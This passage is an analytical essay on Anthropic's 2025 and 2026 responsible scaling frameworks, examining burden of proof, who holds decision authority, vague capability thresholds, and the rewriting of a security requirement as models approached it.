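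This dispute rests on a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Under that rule, development continues until the company is convinced that AI can't be built safely. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and expects this to take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

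The framework gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer authority over development plans, so they could probably have delayed the training run without a vote. Amodei's passage about the delay does not mention the board or the Trust. The board or the Trust may have approved the delay, been consulted or only heard about it afterward.

### How much a written threshold decides

Supporters of safety frameworks hope that a company that commits in advance will find it harder to talk itself into a release. Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal in which development pauses if a measure of danger reaches a set level and a measure of the safeguards has not reached a matching level. Anthropic's thresholds have left much more to judgment, partly because of their wording.

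In May 2025, the company defined its weapons threshold in two ways. Under the framework, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help novices "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. A footnote in the report on Opus 4 described the threshold as significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that helped only with production could meet the footnote's definition but perhaps not the framework's. Both definitions also depend on what counts as significant help.

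The 2026 framework raises a similar problem about who decides. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only if a comparison with rivals' risks "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The executives who would otherwise decide alone will probably be the ones who judge whether that role was major. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making judgment calls about how to interpret the policy.

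It is also unclear whether the November determination triggers mandatory outside review. The framework requires this only for heavily redacted reports on a model that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold as a company but found that its newest model had not, so on a narrow reading the rule would not apply. The company's separate plans for this threshold do include outside review, and the Trust can request a review anyway.

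Tests also leave room for judgment. In 2025 Anthropic planned to rule out dangerous research ability in any model that could not complete a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Failure would be fairly reassuring, but if a model completed the tasks, the company would learn only that it needed harder tests, and someone would still have to decide when the model had reached the real threshold. In 2026 Anthropic conceded that it could not yet specify in much detail which tests would settle the question.

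A company can also rewrite a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's 2025 framework required that a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress have, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing it. Admitting that a model had this capability could have forced Anthropic to halt development. The 2026 version made that level of security a recommendation for the whole industry, so the company could announce in November that it had met its new threshold and continue development. Semafor describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

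The burden of proof also shifted. In 2025 Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. By July 2026 it would consider the research threshold met only "if we determine" that it was. The revision may have made the company more candid, since staff can now report a danger without forcing it to shut down its main business, but such a report also has less effect.

Stelling and colleagues found similar problems across the industry. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The researchers recommend that companies state a probability and a level of harm. That would be clearer, but directors would still have to decide whose estimate of the probability to believe.

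Limits on something measurable leave less room for dispute. Lifland's group would restrict the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because it sees no way for officials to decide whether a particular model is safe enough without making disputed judgments. Inspectors could check such a limit more easily than a claim about biological weapons. Someone would still have to set the limit, and the same amount of computing power may produce more dangerous systems as methods improve.

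Written thresholds influence what companies do. Anthropic prepared the filters for Opus 4 early because it expected a model to reach its weapons threshold soon. Publishing thresholds also lets outsiders see when a company has weakened a promise, as they could with Anthropic's research threshold.

Directors have more formal say over the rules than over individual releases. Under the 2026 framework, executives propose changes and the board must approve them in consultation with the Trust. The 2025 version also had the Responsible Scaling Officer propose updates to the board, so the directors probably approved the rewrite that February. If so, they helped decide what Anthropic had to do when it met the research threshold that November, even if nobody asked them to vote then.
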